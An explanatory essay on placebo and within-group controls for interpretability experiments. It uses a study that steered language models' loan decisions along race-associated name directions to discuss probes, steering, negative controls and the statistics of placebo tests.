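# Placebo and within-group controls in interpretability experiments

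## What is a direction for an attribute, and what else could explain it?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A typical finding is a *direction*, an arrow in the space of the model's internal numbers that points from one kind of input towards another, for instance from prompts with White-associated names towards prompts with Black-associated names. Researchers who find such an arrow tend to conclude that it encodes the *attribute* that separates the two kinds of input, here the race a name suggests. They may well be right, but the standard method produces an arrow for almost any two sets of prompts, and shifting the internal numbers far enough along almost any arrow changes the model's output. The finding therefore needs a control, a second run of the experiment in which the two sets of prompts don't differ in the attribute.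 One such control is the placebo, in which both names in every pair come from the same racial group.

In the mortgage experiment in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), the prompt gives an applicant's name, credit score, income, requested loan, loan-to-value ratio and county, and the model must answer with one letter, A to approve or B to deny. The researchers then copy the prompt and change only the name, using fifteen names for each group.

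### From a name to an activation

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A stack of *layers* then transforms these lists step by step. The list at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*. Llama 2-7B-Chat, which Braun (2025) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each activation is therefore a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, which is why researchers talk about directions. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, though only "A" and "B" matter in the loan example.

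Each layer adds to the activation it receives and passes on the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running total as a *residual stream* that every part of the model reads from and writes to. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

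where attention moves information between token positions and the MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. Thanks to attention, a name near the top of the loan prompt can leave a trace in the activation at the very end, where the model produces its letter. Tripathy and Buckmann read their activations there for that reason. And because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add a vector of their own to it, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

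An attribute may not correspond to one straight direction in this space. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many do. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and Braun thinks the strong version, that all features work this way, is almost certainly false. Failing to find a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the attribute.

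### Three pairs of names

The usual recipe starts from *paired prompts*, identical except for the words that carry the attribute. Write xᵢ⁺ for the version of loan file i with a Black-associated name, xᵢ⁻ for the version with a White-associated name, and h(x) for the activation at some chosen layer and position. Each pair gives

dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)

and the average over all N pairs, v = (d₁ + … + d_N)/N, is the *difference vector*. There are variants. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) recounts, Activation Addition makes do with a single pair, Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many, and another method takes the main axis along which the differences vary.

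Here is the recipe with activations of two numbers instead of 4,096. The numbers are made up.

| Black-associated name | White-associated name | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lakisha (5, 2) | Emily (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Jamal (4, 5) | Greg (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Keisha (6, 2) | Anne (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Average (5, 3) | Average (2, 2) | Average (3, 1) |

The difference vector, (3, 1), is also the difference between the two group averages, (5, 3) − (2, 2), so pairing Lakisha with Greg instead would not change it. Braun notes this equivalence. The pairing does ensure that both groups get exactly the same loan files, so income and credit score cancel.

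### Reading and steering

A direction has two uses, and the milder one is reading an attribute from an activation. Reading means multiplying each coordinate of the activation by the matching coordinate of v and adding the results. Lakisha scores 5×3 + 2×1 = 17, Jamal 17, Keisha 20, Anne 11, Greg 9 and Emily 4. The point halfway between the group averages, (3.5, 2.5), scores 13, so 13 is a natural boundary, and all six names fall on the correct side of it. A direction used this way is a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Researchers often fit a probe's weights to labelled examples instead of averaging differences, but the reading step is the same.

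Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* that a good probe establishes a correlation between activations and a property, but doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

*Steering* is meant to settle whether the model uses a direction. The researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv as the model runs, where α sets the strength, and observes the output. With α = 1, Emily moves from (1, 1) to (4, 2) and now scores 14, just over the boundary. If the model approved Emily's loan before and denies it now, the decision has flipped. The *flip rate* is the share of decisions that flip. Because steering intervenes on the model and measures the effect, I would trust it over a probe for any claim about use. It still falls short of an explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that a push along one vector can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a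 route unrelated to the intended mechanism.

### Why separation proves so little

Placing all six names on the correct side is not enough to show that a direction encodes race, because names can be separated just as well when they are split without any attribute in mind. For example, we can take only the white-associated names and put Emily in one set and Greg and Anne in the other. The set averages are (1, 1) and (2.5, 2.5), and their difference is (1.5, 1.5). Along that direction, Emily scores 3 and Greg and Anne each score 7.5, so the halfway point of 5.25 separates the two sets perfectly. The vector is about two thirds as long as the one between the racial groups.

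More dimensions make this worse. Two sets of names have the same average activation only if their averages match in all 4,096 coordinates. If a researcher holds the loan file fixed and collects one activation for each of thirty names, then for any split of the names into two groups, even one made by coin toss, some flat boundary separates the groups, barring unlikely alignments among the activations.

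Testing on new names helps a good deal here, because a random split contains no pattern that could carry over to them. It does not help rule out real differences between the groups other than race.

A *control condition* repeats the experiment without the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same, including the recipe, the layer, the number of pairs and the strength of the push. If the effect remains, it did not need the supposed cause. If the effect shrinks, the supposed cause might account for the difference. A control omits only what its designer thought to omit, so the choice of control depends on which rival explanation the experimenter wants to test.

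### Five explanations of the same success

Suppose a researcher builds v from *between-group pairs*, whose members differ in the attribute, and finds that the probe sorts new names correctly and steering flips approvals to denials. At least five explanations fit these results.

The hoped-for explanation is that v reflects the attribute itself. On this account, the model has learned which names suggest which race, v points along its representation of that, and the loan decision depends on that representation.

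Another possible explanation is *incidental token variation*, the differences between particular words that have nothing to do with the attribute. For example, one name may take three tokens where another takes one, or a name may belong to somebody famous. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the two sides of a contrast in practice often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing, so the resulting direction may encode artifacts. Loan prompts that differ only in the name avoid most of these problems, but the names themselves still differ in ways unrelated to race. If race were the only difference within each pair in the toy table, and moved the activation by the same amount every time, the three differences would be identical, but they are (4, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). Averaging over more names gradually reduces these name-specific effects. Running the same fifteen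 names through hundreds of loan files does not, because the same effects recur in every file.

The third possible explanation is the fitting procedure, which can produce a direction even from random data. In early work on image classifiers, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, fitted a linear classifier to tell pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures, and took the perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's direction. Because a random set of pictures also yields a direction, they refitted the classifier, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and kept a concept only if a t-test found that its scores differed consistently from the neutral value. This check looks inadequate, because *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% for the t-test. It recommends shuffling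 the labels instead, which shows what the procedure returns when the labels mean nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a starker example. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotion in a dead fish. The paper's counterpart to the fish is BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe still used its activations to predict with nontrivial accuracy whether a sentence was positive or negative. This is likely because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, and the probe can learn which numbers go with which label. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a comparison, such as the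 probe's score on a control task with meaningless labels.

General disruption is a particular worry for steering, because a large added vector moves the activation to places that the later layers were not trained to handle. With α = 5, Emily ends up at (16, 6), nowhere near any name in the table. Braun expects incoherent output when this happens. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports something similar in models steered towards concepts such as Paris. The concept-specific effect rose with the strength of the push, peaked, and then declined as the output degraded. A reader would notice this damage in free text, but not in the loan set-up, where Tripathy and Buckmann block every token except A and B. Even a badly disrupted model still returns one of those letters, and if it happens to be B, the result looks just like discrimination.

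The last possible explanation is a *correlated attribute*, a property that differs between the groups along with the intended one. The Black-associated names on a list might be rarer in the training text, or suggest a younger or poorer applicant. This is harder to remove than token quirks, because averaging preserves a consistent difference in rarity as well as it preserves the difference in race. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) calls such vectors entangled, meaning that a single direction contains several concepts. Braun gives an example from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems assigned to words. Subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "nurse". Braun also cites work in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

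The answer format could also explain the effect. Tan and colleagues found that models may favour one answer letter over another even when the examples used to build the direction are balanced, and Braun uses this finding to explain some of the unreliability of steering. In the loan example, a vector that only pushes towards "B" would turn approvals into denials, but it would do the reverse if B stood for approval.

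No single control addresses all of these alternative explanations. Several controls use a *null direction*, which is any comparison direction that a researcher builds to lack the attribute. These controls differ in which other properties the null direction keeps.

| Rival explanation | Kind of control |
|---|---|
| Incidental token variation | A *placebo direction*: the same recipe on *within-group pairs*, such as Emily and Greg, whose members differ in wording but share the attribute |
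| Fitting procedure | The same recipe with shuffled group labels, or on a network with random weights; scores on names outside the fitting set |
| General disruption | Random directions at the same *dose* (how strongly the push disturbs the model); a check that the output stays coherent |
| Correlated attribute | Pairs that match on the suspect property, such as equally rare names, or pairs that differ in that property alone |
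| Answer format | The same test with the answer letters exchanged, or with another way of asking for the decision |

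## Why is a comparison that should show nothing informative?

Social scientists worked out the logic of placebos in studies of elections and public policy, and most of it carries over to experiments on names in a loan prompt. They use "placebo" to mean a control analysis. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, define a placebo test as a check for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold, but might appear if they fail in some relevant way.

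Their recurring example is a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television in Ukraine. Around the 2014 election, precincts with clearer reception of Russian news broadcasts gave more of their votes to pro-Russian parties. The broadcasts may have swayed voters, or the transmitters may have reached places that already leaned towards Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore looked at reception of Russian sports channels, which presumably doesn't sway voters but depends on transmitter locations in much the same way. Precincts with clearer sports reception did not vote more for pro-Russian parties, which counts against the second explanation.

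Eggers and colleagues sort placebo tests by whether the researcher alters the study's treatment, outcome or population. The sports channels are an altered treatment. Peisakhin and Rozenas altered the outcome by keeping the news signal but replacing votes with things the broadcasts could not have changed, such as the share of Russian speakers in a precinct. They altered the population by looking at Ukrainians with satellite television, who do not depend on the signal from the ground.

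Eggers and colleagues collected 110 placebo tests that four leading political science journals published between 2009 and 2018. Their *Supporting Information for “Placebo Tests for Causal Inference”* reports that 64 tests altered the outcome, 34 altered the treatment and 12 altered the population. These proportions are rough because the list includes only a sample of the simplest checks.

### Removing the effect but keeping the bias

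The result of the main analysis has three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

Eggers and colleagues show that a placebo test for bias is informative if the true effect in the placebo is zero and the placebo is biased exactly when the main analysis is, given some technical conditions on the sampling error. A placebo estimate far from zero can then only come from bias or chance.

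These requirements conflict because removing the effect means changing something, and any change may also remove the bias. For example, some studies compare candidates who barely won an election with candidates who barely lost, assuming that luck decided the outcome. A popular placebo repeats the comparison at an arbitrary vote share, such as 40%, that doesn't decide the election. But the usual worry is that some candidates can manipulate their vote share to get past 50%. Nobody has a reason to do that at 40%, so the placebo will show no difference whether or not anyone does it at 50%. Using a random direction to test for token variation has the same shortcoming. The direction wasn't built from names, so it can't show the effect of incidental differences between them.

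Epidemiologists call the same device a *negative control*, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives parallel conditions. The exposure under study must not affect a control outcome, a control exposure must not affect the outcome under study, and either kind of control must share the suspected sources of bias. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) mentions air pollution and mortality. Pollution cannot cause earlier deaths, so the next day's pollution can serve as a control exposure and the previous day's deaths as a control outcome. The season could still link pollution to deaths in either comparison, and if an association appears there, the season may be inflating the main result too.

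Researchers rarely defend the claim that the control shares the bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias the control was meant to address and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it. Data cannot verify that the control shares the bias, so without an explanation, readers have little reason to trust a clean result.

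### Two names from the same group

In the loan experiment, the treatment is the change from a White-associated to a Black-associated name, the outcome is the decision, and the population is a set of loan files given to a particular model. A within-group pair changes the treatment by replacing Emily with Greg, another White-associated name, instead of Lakisha. The loan files, the layer and the averaging stay the same.

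The other types have counterparts too. To alter the outcome, a researcher could steer with the race vector and ask a question that race has no bearing on, such as whether the requested loan exceeds the applicant's income. The network with random weights from the dead-salmon paper is roughly an altered population, because it never learned which names suggest which race.

Within-group pairs roughly meet the no-effect condition because both names suggest the same race, so swapping them should not produce a race effect. But if Emily strongly suggests a White applicant and Greg does so only weakly, the swap slightly changes the suggested race, and the placebo contains a small amount of the real treatment.

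Within-group pairs also avoid a problem that affected the television study. Sports and news transmitters share sites, so sports reception could predict votes simply because it correlates with news reception. Eggers and colleagues recommend holding the real treatment fixed when testing a placebo treatment, which within-group pairs do by construction.

The shared-bias condition takes more care, because names within a group have to differ in wording about as much as names across groups do. Emily and Emma, for example, are too similar to make a good pair. If the White-associated names on the list are all single tokens while the Black-associated names range from one to four, pairs of White-associated names will vary less in token count than the main comparison, and the placebo will pass too easily. The obvious remedy is to build placebos from both groups.

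### How far a small effect should move anyone

Three of the explanations for a successful direction are that it encodes the attribute, that it reflects incidental token variation, and that it reflects a correlated attribute, such as the rarity of the names. Suppose each starts with a probability of 1/3. The researcher then builds a placebo direction from within-group pairs, steers the model with it, and finds only a small effect on the loan decisions.

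If the attribute drives the main result, the placebo effect should be small, say with probability 0.8, though general disruption could still produce a large one. If token variation drives the main result, the placebo should have nearly as large an effect as the main comparison, because Emily and Greg differ in wording just as Emily and Lakisha do. The probability of a small effect is then only 0.1. If rarity drives the result, and the names within each group are about equally rare, the placebo contains no difference in rarity, so the probability of a small effect is again 0.8.

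All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of a small effect and divides by the total. For the attribute, the equal starting probabilities cancel and leave

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.8 / 1.7 ≈ 0.47

The table gives the rest, along with a weaker placebo that has a 0.7 chance of giving a small result even if token variation is the cause.

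| Explanation | Before | Chance of a small effect | After | Chance with a weak placebo | After a weak placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Token variation | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Correlated attribute | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The good placebo nearly rules out token variation and raises the probabilities of the attribute and rarity explanations equally. A second, independent placebo with the same result would lower the probability of token variation below 0.01 and raise that of the attribute to just under 0.5. No number of such placebos could raise it above 0.5, because every one of those results is equally likely if rarity is the explanation. Distinguishing the attribute from rarity requires other evidence, such as a comparison of names matched on frequency.

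The weak placebo has little effect, possibly because the researcher paired near-identical names. Another possible reason is that the placebo direction averages over many more names than the main direction, so the quirks of single names cancel out in the placebo direction but not in the main one. The outcome looks the same as before, a small effect where there should be none, but token variation has only dropped from 0.33 to 0.30.

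A large placebo effect would be evidence in the other direction. Token variation would rise to 0.69 with the good placebo and to 0.43 with the weak one.

According to Eggers and colleagues, a test is informative only if it fails more often when the suspected problem exists than when it does not. The good placebo fails 90% of the time under token variation and 20% of the time otherwise, while the weak one fails 30% and 20% of the time. They treat Bayes' rule as an aid to thinking and don't expect researchers to fill in real probabilities. That seems wise for names as well, since nobody has a good estimate of how often token variation alone would produce a given flip rate.

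### What a non-significant placebo leaves open

Most papers that run a placebo report whether its effect was statistically significant, which is a poor guide to how it compares with the main effect. Suppose that steering with the race vector lowers the approval rate by 12 percentage points and steering with the placebo lowers it by 6, each with a standard error of 5. The race effect is 2.4 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold of 1.96, and the placebo effect is only 1.2. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is 6 points with a standard error of √(25 + 25) ≈ 7.1. Because the difference is smaller than its standard error, these results don't show that race matters and wording doesn't. *Slamming the sham* (Gelman and Vákár, 2019) describes sorting results by significance as a common mistake in applied statistics.

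A placebo test can also pass simply because its estimate is imprecise. Eggers and colleagues include an example from a study of democracy and feed-in tariffs, a policy to support renewable energy. The placebo test looked at policies that are less attractive to politicians. According to a footnote in the *Supporting Information*, the placebo estimate in one version was larger than the main effect, but the test still "passed" because the standard error was large.

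Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, would reverse the burden of proof. The researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter, from a lower limit ε_L to an upper limit ε_U, and then takes as the null hypothesis that the true difference lies outside that range. Write μ_T and μ_C for the averages of the treated and control groups and σ for their common standard deviation. In the simplest version, one test has to reject

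(μ_T − μ_C)/σ ≤ ε_L

and another has to reject

(μ_T − μ_C)/σ ≥ ε_U

before the researcher may call the groups equivalent. Their article sets altered treatments aside, but the arithmetic works for those too.

The loan example is simpler in percentage points, without dividing by σ. Say the researcher considers a shift of up to 3 points in the approval rate negligible. Two placebos each shift it by 1 point, one with a standard error of 0.8 and the other with a standard error of 3. Neither differs significantly from zero, so both pass the ordinary test. A placebo passes the equivalence test at the 5% level if its 90% confidence interval fits inside ±3. The precise placebo passes with an interval from −0.3 to 2.3, but the imprecise one fails with an interval from −3.9 to 5.9. Hartman and Hidalgo also suggest reporting the narrowest range that the data support, here ±2.3 and ±5.9, so that readers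 can judge whether it is narrow enough.

Choosing the equivalence margin of 3 points is difficult. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) describes two problems that equivalence testing does not solve. First, a small bias in the control may accompany a substantial bias in the main comparison. If within-group pairs contain only a tenth of the token variation of between-group pairs, and the effect is proportional to that variation, then a 1-point placebo effect is compatible with 10 points of bias in the main result. Second, opposing biases can cancel and leave the control near zero.

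A placebo will show no effect if the experiment cannot detect effects at all. Laboratory scientists guard against this with a *positive control*, a condition in which they know an effect should appear. Hunter and colleagues describe a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. The screen includes an antibiotic that reliably prevents the film, to check that prevention is possible in that set-up. A steering experiment on loans could include a direction for credit score, which ought to change decisions if anything does. A positive control matters most when the race vector and the placebo both have effects near zero, because a clear effect from the race vector would already show that the set-up can detect one.

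### The incentive to pass

Researchers hope that a placebo test will find no significant effect, so they may be less likely to report one that does. *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals* (Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, 2023) examined 377 papers published in 11 journals between 2009 and 2021. Even if the true effect in every placebo test were zero, 5% of the tests should be significant at the 5% level by chance, and 2.5% should be significant in the same direction as the main result. The average shares per paper were 3.10% and 1.29%. Some of the placebos probably had a real problem to detect, so the true shortfall is likely to be larger. In about 99% of the papers, the authors concluded that the placebos supported their research design.

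Dreber and colleagues can't tell whether authors leave out the failures or journals reject the papers that report them. They propose a stricter standard, under which a placebo effect should not differ significantly from zero and should differ significantly from the main effect. The 12-point and 6-point results above would not meet this standard.

Researchers can also be tempted to choose a placebo that shows no effect when they work with names. They can probably find one, because there are many ways to split fifteen White-associated names into pairs, and many layers and strengths at which to steer. But this is easier to guard against than in economics, where researchers have often seen the data before they could register a plan. Someone studying a language model can commit to the names and the layer in advance and then generate fresh loan files. If the model's weights are public, a sceptic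 can rerun the placebo with different names.

### When the placebo shows something

A failed placebo doesn't necessarily refute the main claim. At the 5% level, one placebo in twenty will fail by chance alone. The placebo may also have a flaw that the main comparison lacks, for instance if one of its few names is a famous person's. Or the bias may be real but small. Ye, He and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Role of placebo samples in observational studies* that evidence of bias does not necessarily nullify a causal conclusion. If the race vector cut approvals by 30 points and a well-matched placebo cut them by 3, token variation would be a poor explanation for the 30-point drop.

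Some placebo effect is expected with flip rates because they cannot be negative. A push in any direction that flips a few borderline files produces a positive rate.

Subtracting the placebo effect from the main effect removes the bias only if the bias is equal in both comparisons, as Ye and colleagues point out. A placebo test needs a weaker assumption, that the biases occur together. Subtraction also reduces precision. When both estimates are independent and have the same standard error, their difference has twice the variance of either one.

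Gelman and Vákár illustrate the problem with experiments from the 1980s on chick brains. Researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency split each brain, exposed one half to a magnetic field, and measured the flow of calcium. They ran 38 such experiments at frequencies from 1 to 510 Hz, and repeated each one with the field switched off. These sham results averaged 0.01 and varied even less than their standard errors implied, so they showed no sign of bias. The researchers subtracted them from the real results anyway, then speculated at length about which frequencies had come out significant.

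Gelman and Vákár would fit one model to both sets of results. In experiment j, the real result estimates θ_j + b_j, where θ_j is the effect and b_j the bias, and the sham result estimates b_j alone. The model learns from all the experiments together how much the biases vary. In a simplified version, where the biases average zero with standard deviation σ_b, the sham result has standard error s₀, and there is no prior information about the effect, the estimate becomes

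effect ≈ main result − k × sham result, with k = σ_b² / (σ_b² + s₀²)

If the biases hardly vary, k is near 0 and the sham results have almost no effect on the estimate. If they vary a lot compared with the noise, k approaches 1, which is full subtraction. If we treat the 12-point and 6-point results above as such a pair, a σ_b of 5 gives k = ½ and an effect of 9 points with a standard error of 6.1. Full subtraction would give 6 points with a standard error of 7.1.

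Gelman (2026), in *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance*, returned to this after Miha Gazvoda applied the chick-brain model to placebo tests in general. He noticed that biomedical statisticians subtract the placebo estimate by default, even if it is indistinguishable from zero, while economists tend to ignore the estimate if it is not significant. Gelman generally recommends a partial adjustment, with the amount estimated from replications where they exist. For a one-off experiment, the amount has to come from prior information, and he says he has no good examples of how to do that.

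A commenter on Gelman's post objected that a placebo used to correct the main result can no longer serve as a test of it. The corrected analysis has its own assumptions, which need their own placebo, and so on. This fair objection is a reason to keep some within-group pairs out of any correction.

Names offer plenty of replications, since every new way of pairing the White-associated names gives another placebo direction. But the chick-brain model does not transfer directly, because the race vector has a natural orientation, from White-associated to Black-associated names, and a within-group pair has none. Swapping Emily and Greg reverses the vector and, for small pushes, roughly reverses its effect on approvals. If orientations are chosen at random, the average placebo effect is close to zero however strongly the names affect approvals, so subtracting it corrects nothing. Instead, the spread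 of the placebo effects should be included in the standard error of the race effect. If the race vector lowers approvals by 12 points with a standard error of 2, and placebo directions typically move them by 5 points in either direction, a better standard error is √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4.

Drug-safety researchers use spread in a similar way. Bots and colleagues describe running the same analysis on dozens of medicines that do not cause the outcome, then using the spread of those results to recalibrate the p-value for the drug under study.

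Eggers and colleagues describe a case in which placebo comparisons suggested that a p-value was far too small. Achen and Bartels had argued that shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916 cost Woodrow Wilson votes in the beach counties, and they calculated a p-value of 0.01 by treating the counties as independent. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of coastal state and election year in which no shark attacked anyone. They found a significant gap between coastal and other counties in 27% of them, and an estimate larger than New Jersey's in 32%, which suggests a p-value of about 0.32. Coastal counties share political events unrelated to sharks, so their votes are not independent. Hundreds of loan files that reuse the same fifteen names similarly share the quirks of those names, so a standard error that treats the files as independent will be too small.

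## What have experiments with same-group pairs found?

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a within-group placebo in their mortgage experiment, using names from both groups. The placebo repeats two of their findings, that there is a difference inside the model and that this difference can change decisions, so this section describes those findings first.

### Loan decisions that barely differ

The experiment uses 1,500 loan files, each written once with a White-associated name and once with a Black-associated name. Credit scores fall into 20 bands and loan-to-value ratios into 15. Incomes run from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. The main model is Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer model with public weights. Google built it and tuned it to follow instructions and avoid stereotyping.

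Gemma approved 27.27% of the files with White-associated names and 27.13% of the same files with Black-associated names. Only 22 files got different decisions under the two names. Gemma approved 12 of them only with the White-associated name and 10 only with the Black-associated name, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.83). Its confidence did not differ significantly between the names either. Gemma approved files with higher credit scores more often, so it was using the financial information.

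Names signalling Black and White identities also had similar effects in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which measured how cues to a person's identity shift a model's responses. The shifts for the two groups correlated at about 0.99 when the cue was a name and at 0.89 when it was an explicit description. Shifts from two different kinds of cue to the same identity correlated at only 0.66, averaged over groups, so the kind of cue mattered more than the group.

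### A difference that grows with depth

Gemma's internal representations of the two versions of a file do differ. Tripathy and Buckmann computed the difference vector, which they call μ, at every layer. Its length rises from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then drops to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race as it processes the prompt and suppresses it just before answering.

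The raw lengths probably exaggerate both trends. μ is about 1% of the size of a single activation both at layer 24, where the growth begins, and at layer 46, where μ peaks, so the activations must have grown roughly in proportion to μ.

The final drop could occur because Gemma rescales its activation just before converting it into probabilities. Every vector would be shorter if measured after that step. The activations of paired prompts point in almost the same direction throughout the model, but slightly less so in the last layer. This fits rescaling better than suppression, which should bring the activations closer together by removing the difference between them.

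Differences between activations can also grow with depth when the prompts differ in something other than race. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared activations under six kinds of prompt pair and divided each change by the size of the activations. The change was smallest for pairs that asked about the same attribute at the same level of detail, but it grew with depth in all six kinds. The growing gap between Emily and Lakisha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the gap between Emily and Greg grows.

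### Pushing approvals into denials

To find out whether the difference matters for decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered one layer at a time with

h + dαμ

where d is +1 for a push towards the Black-associated average and −1 for a push towards the White-associated one. The strength α goes up to 40. Since μ is about 1% of the activation at layer 24, the strongest push there is about 40% as large as the activation itself.

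One experiment steered Gemma on a random sample of 100 file pairs. Before steering, Gemma approved 32 of the files with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names.

| Starting point | Push towards | Flip they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | Black-associated average | Approval to denial | Almost all 32 flip at layers 18 to 24 with α = 40 |
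| Black-associated name, approved | White-associated average | Approval to denial | Little effect |
| White-associated name, denied | Black-associated average | Denial to approval | Little effect |
| Black-associated name, denied | White-associated average | Denial to approval | Little effect |

The approved files with Black-associated names are a useful check on general disruption. Gemma denies nearly three quarters of all applications, so a confused model might simply fall back on "B", and a push in any direction would then turn approvals into denials. But these files received pushes of exactly the same length in the opposite direction, and few of them flipped. (Tripathy and Buckmann's prose calls these files denials, apparently by mistake, since it discusses the denied ones separately.)

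A vector that merely favours the letter "B" would not fully explain the results either. Reversing it should favour "A" and turn some denials into approvals, but hardly any of the denied applications changed. This argument is weaker, because the denied applications may have been much further from the borderline than the approved ones.

Steering in the late layers did little, even though μ is longest there, so Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24 instead. With α = 10, the vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals. The vectors from layers 44 and 46 were more effective than layer 24's own. In their view, this shows that the late difference is a real signal about race that the model has learned not to use, rather than accumulated noise.

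The late vectors contain something that can change decisions at layer 24, but it is less clear that they contain more of it than earlier vectors do. The vector from layer 46 is about 1% of the size of the activation at its own layer. Activations at layer 24 are smaller, so the same α produces a larger change relative to them.

Parts of this result also held in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models made similar decisions for the two groups, and in both the difference vector grew with depth. Steering changed Qwen's decisions, but mainly in later layers, and the asymmetry was reversed, with the largest effect on prompts with Black-associated names. The reversal may mean that the two models associate race with credit risk differently, but a direction unrelated to race could also push decisions one way in one model and the other way in another.

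In Llama, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, so the model was more likely to write something else. Tripathy and Buckmann rightly treat this as a sign of incoherence, which comparing only the two letters would not have revealed.

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched Gemma for race with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break an activation into thousands of features in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. The features that differed most between the paired prompts had no evident connection to race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. A third possibility, which the placebo addresses, is that much of the difference vector is not about race.

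### The same steps within one group

For the placebo, both names in a pair come from the same list. One set of pairs uses only White-associated names and another only Black-associated names. Tripathy and Buckmann then repeated the main analysis. They averaged the differences to get a placebo vector for each group and measured its length at every layer, both raw and relative to the activations:

ρ = ‖μ‖ / (average length of the two mean activations)

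where the two mean activations are those of the first and the second members of the pairs. Finally, they steered with the placebo vectors and counted how many approvals became denials.

Both placebo vectors were much shorter than the race vector, in raw length and in ρ, and both flipped far fewer approvals. The paper shows these results in graphs and gives no numbers in the text. Tripathy and Buckmann infer that "name-level token variation alone is not enough" to produce the original results. They add that the names must come from contrasting racial groups to produce a difference that can change decisions.

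The first inference is reasonable because if any two sets of names could produce a long vector that turns approvals into denials, the within-group pairs should have produced one too.

The paper omits two details, either of which could make this a weak placebo and so weaken the evidence. The first is the order of the names within each pair. In the main experiment, the Black-associated name always comes first in the subtraction, but two White-associated names have no natural order, and a random order shrinks the average difference for reasons unrelated to race. The second is whether the placebo vectors were rescaled before steering. If they weren't, α = 40 times a shorter vector is a weaker push, so fewer flips would be expected.

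Having only fifteen names per group is a more serious limit than the number of loan files, because other names might give a different placebo vector. Even if a placebo vector had flipped none of 32 approvals, its true flip rate could be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level, but that is far below the near-total flips with the race vector.

The second inference goes further than the evidence. Lists of names from different racial groups can also differ in other ways, such as how rare the names are, and the placebo removes those differences along with the racial one. The results are also only for Gemma. A placebo in Qwen would have been especially informative because Qwen's asymmetry was the opposite of Gemma's. Tripathy and Buckmann also describe no placebo for the vectors they moved from late layers to layer 24, where the flips were most dramatic.

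Some separate evidence suggests that wording matters less in the middle of a model. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that the activations of paraphrases are rather dissimilar in early layers and very similar in central ones, plausibly because early layers still reflect the particular words while central layers mostly reflect their meaning. A small placebo effect in layers 18 to 24, which are in the middle of Gemma, would fit this finding. But the argument applies less clearly to names, because Emily and Greg are not paraphrases and suggest different people, usually of different genders.

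Within-group pairs can also isolate one incidental property at a time. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) built 200 pairs of names that suggest the same race and gender and are close in frequency and length. In each pair, one name is a single token in the model's vocabulary and the other is split into a few pieces. The paper used half of the pairs to choose the layer and the directions, and the other half to test them. In the loan experiment, a difference vector from such pairs would show how much tokenisation contributes.

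### Gender and random word pairs

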